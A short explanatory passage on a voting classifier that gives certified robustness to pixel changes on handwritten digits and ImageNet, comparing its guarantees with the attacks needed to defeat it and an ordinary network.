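The voting classifier labelled about 97% of the test digits correctly, and for more than half of them the guarantee covered any change to 8 pixels. Keeping fewer pixels lowers Δ but makes the digits harder to recognise, and accuracy was about 32% when only 5 pixels were kept. On ImageNet, the median guarantee covered any change to 16 pixels.

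The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the classifier estimates the vote shares from a sample. It covers the result of the vote, but not the prediction the underlying network makes when used alone on a complete image.

The strongest attacks that Levine and Feizi tried on digits needed a median of 31 changed pixels to defeat the voting classifier, compared with 9 for Schott and colleagues' ordinary network. The guarantee covers 8 changed pixels on a typical digit, so the smallest number that would defeat the voting classifier is between 9 and about 31.
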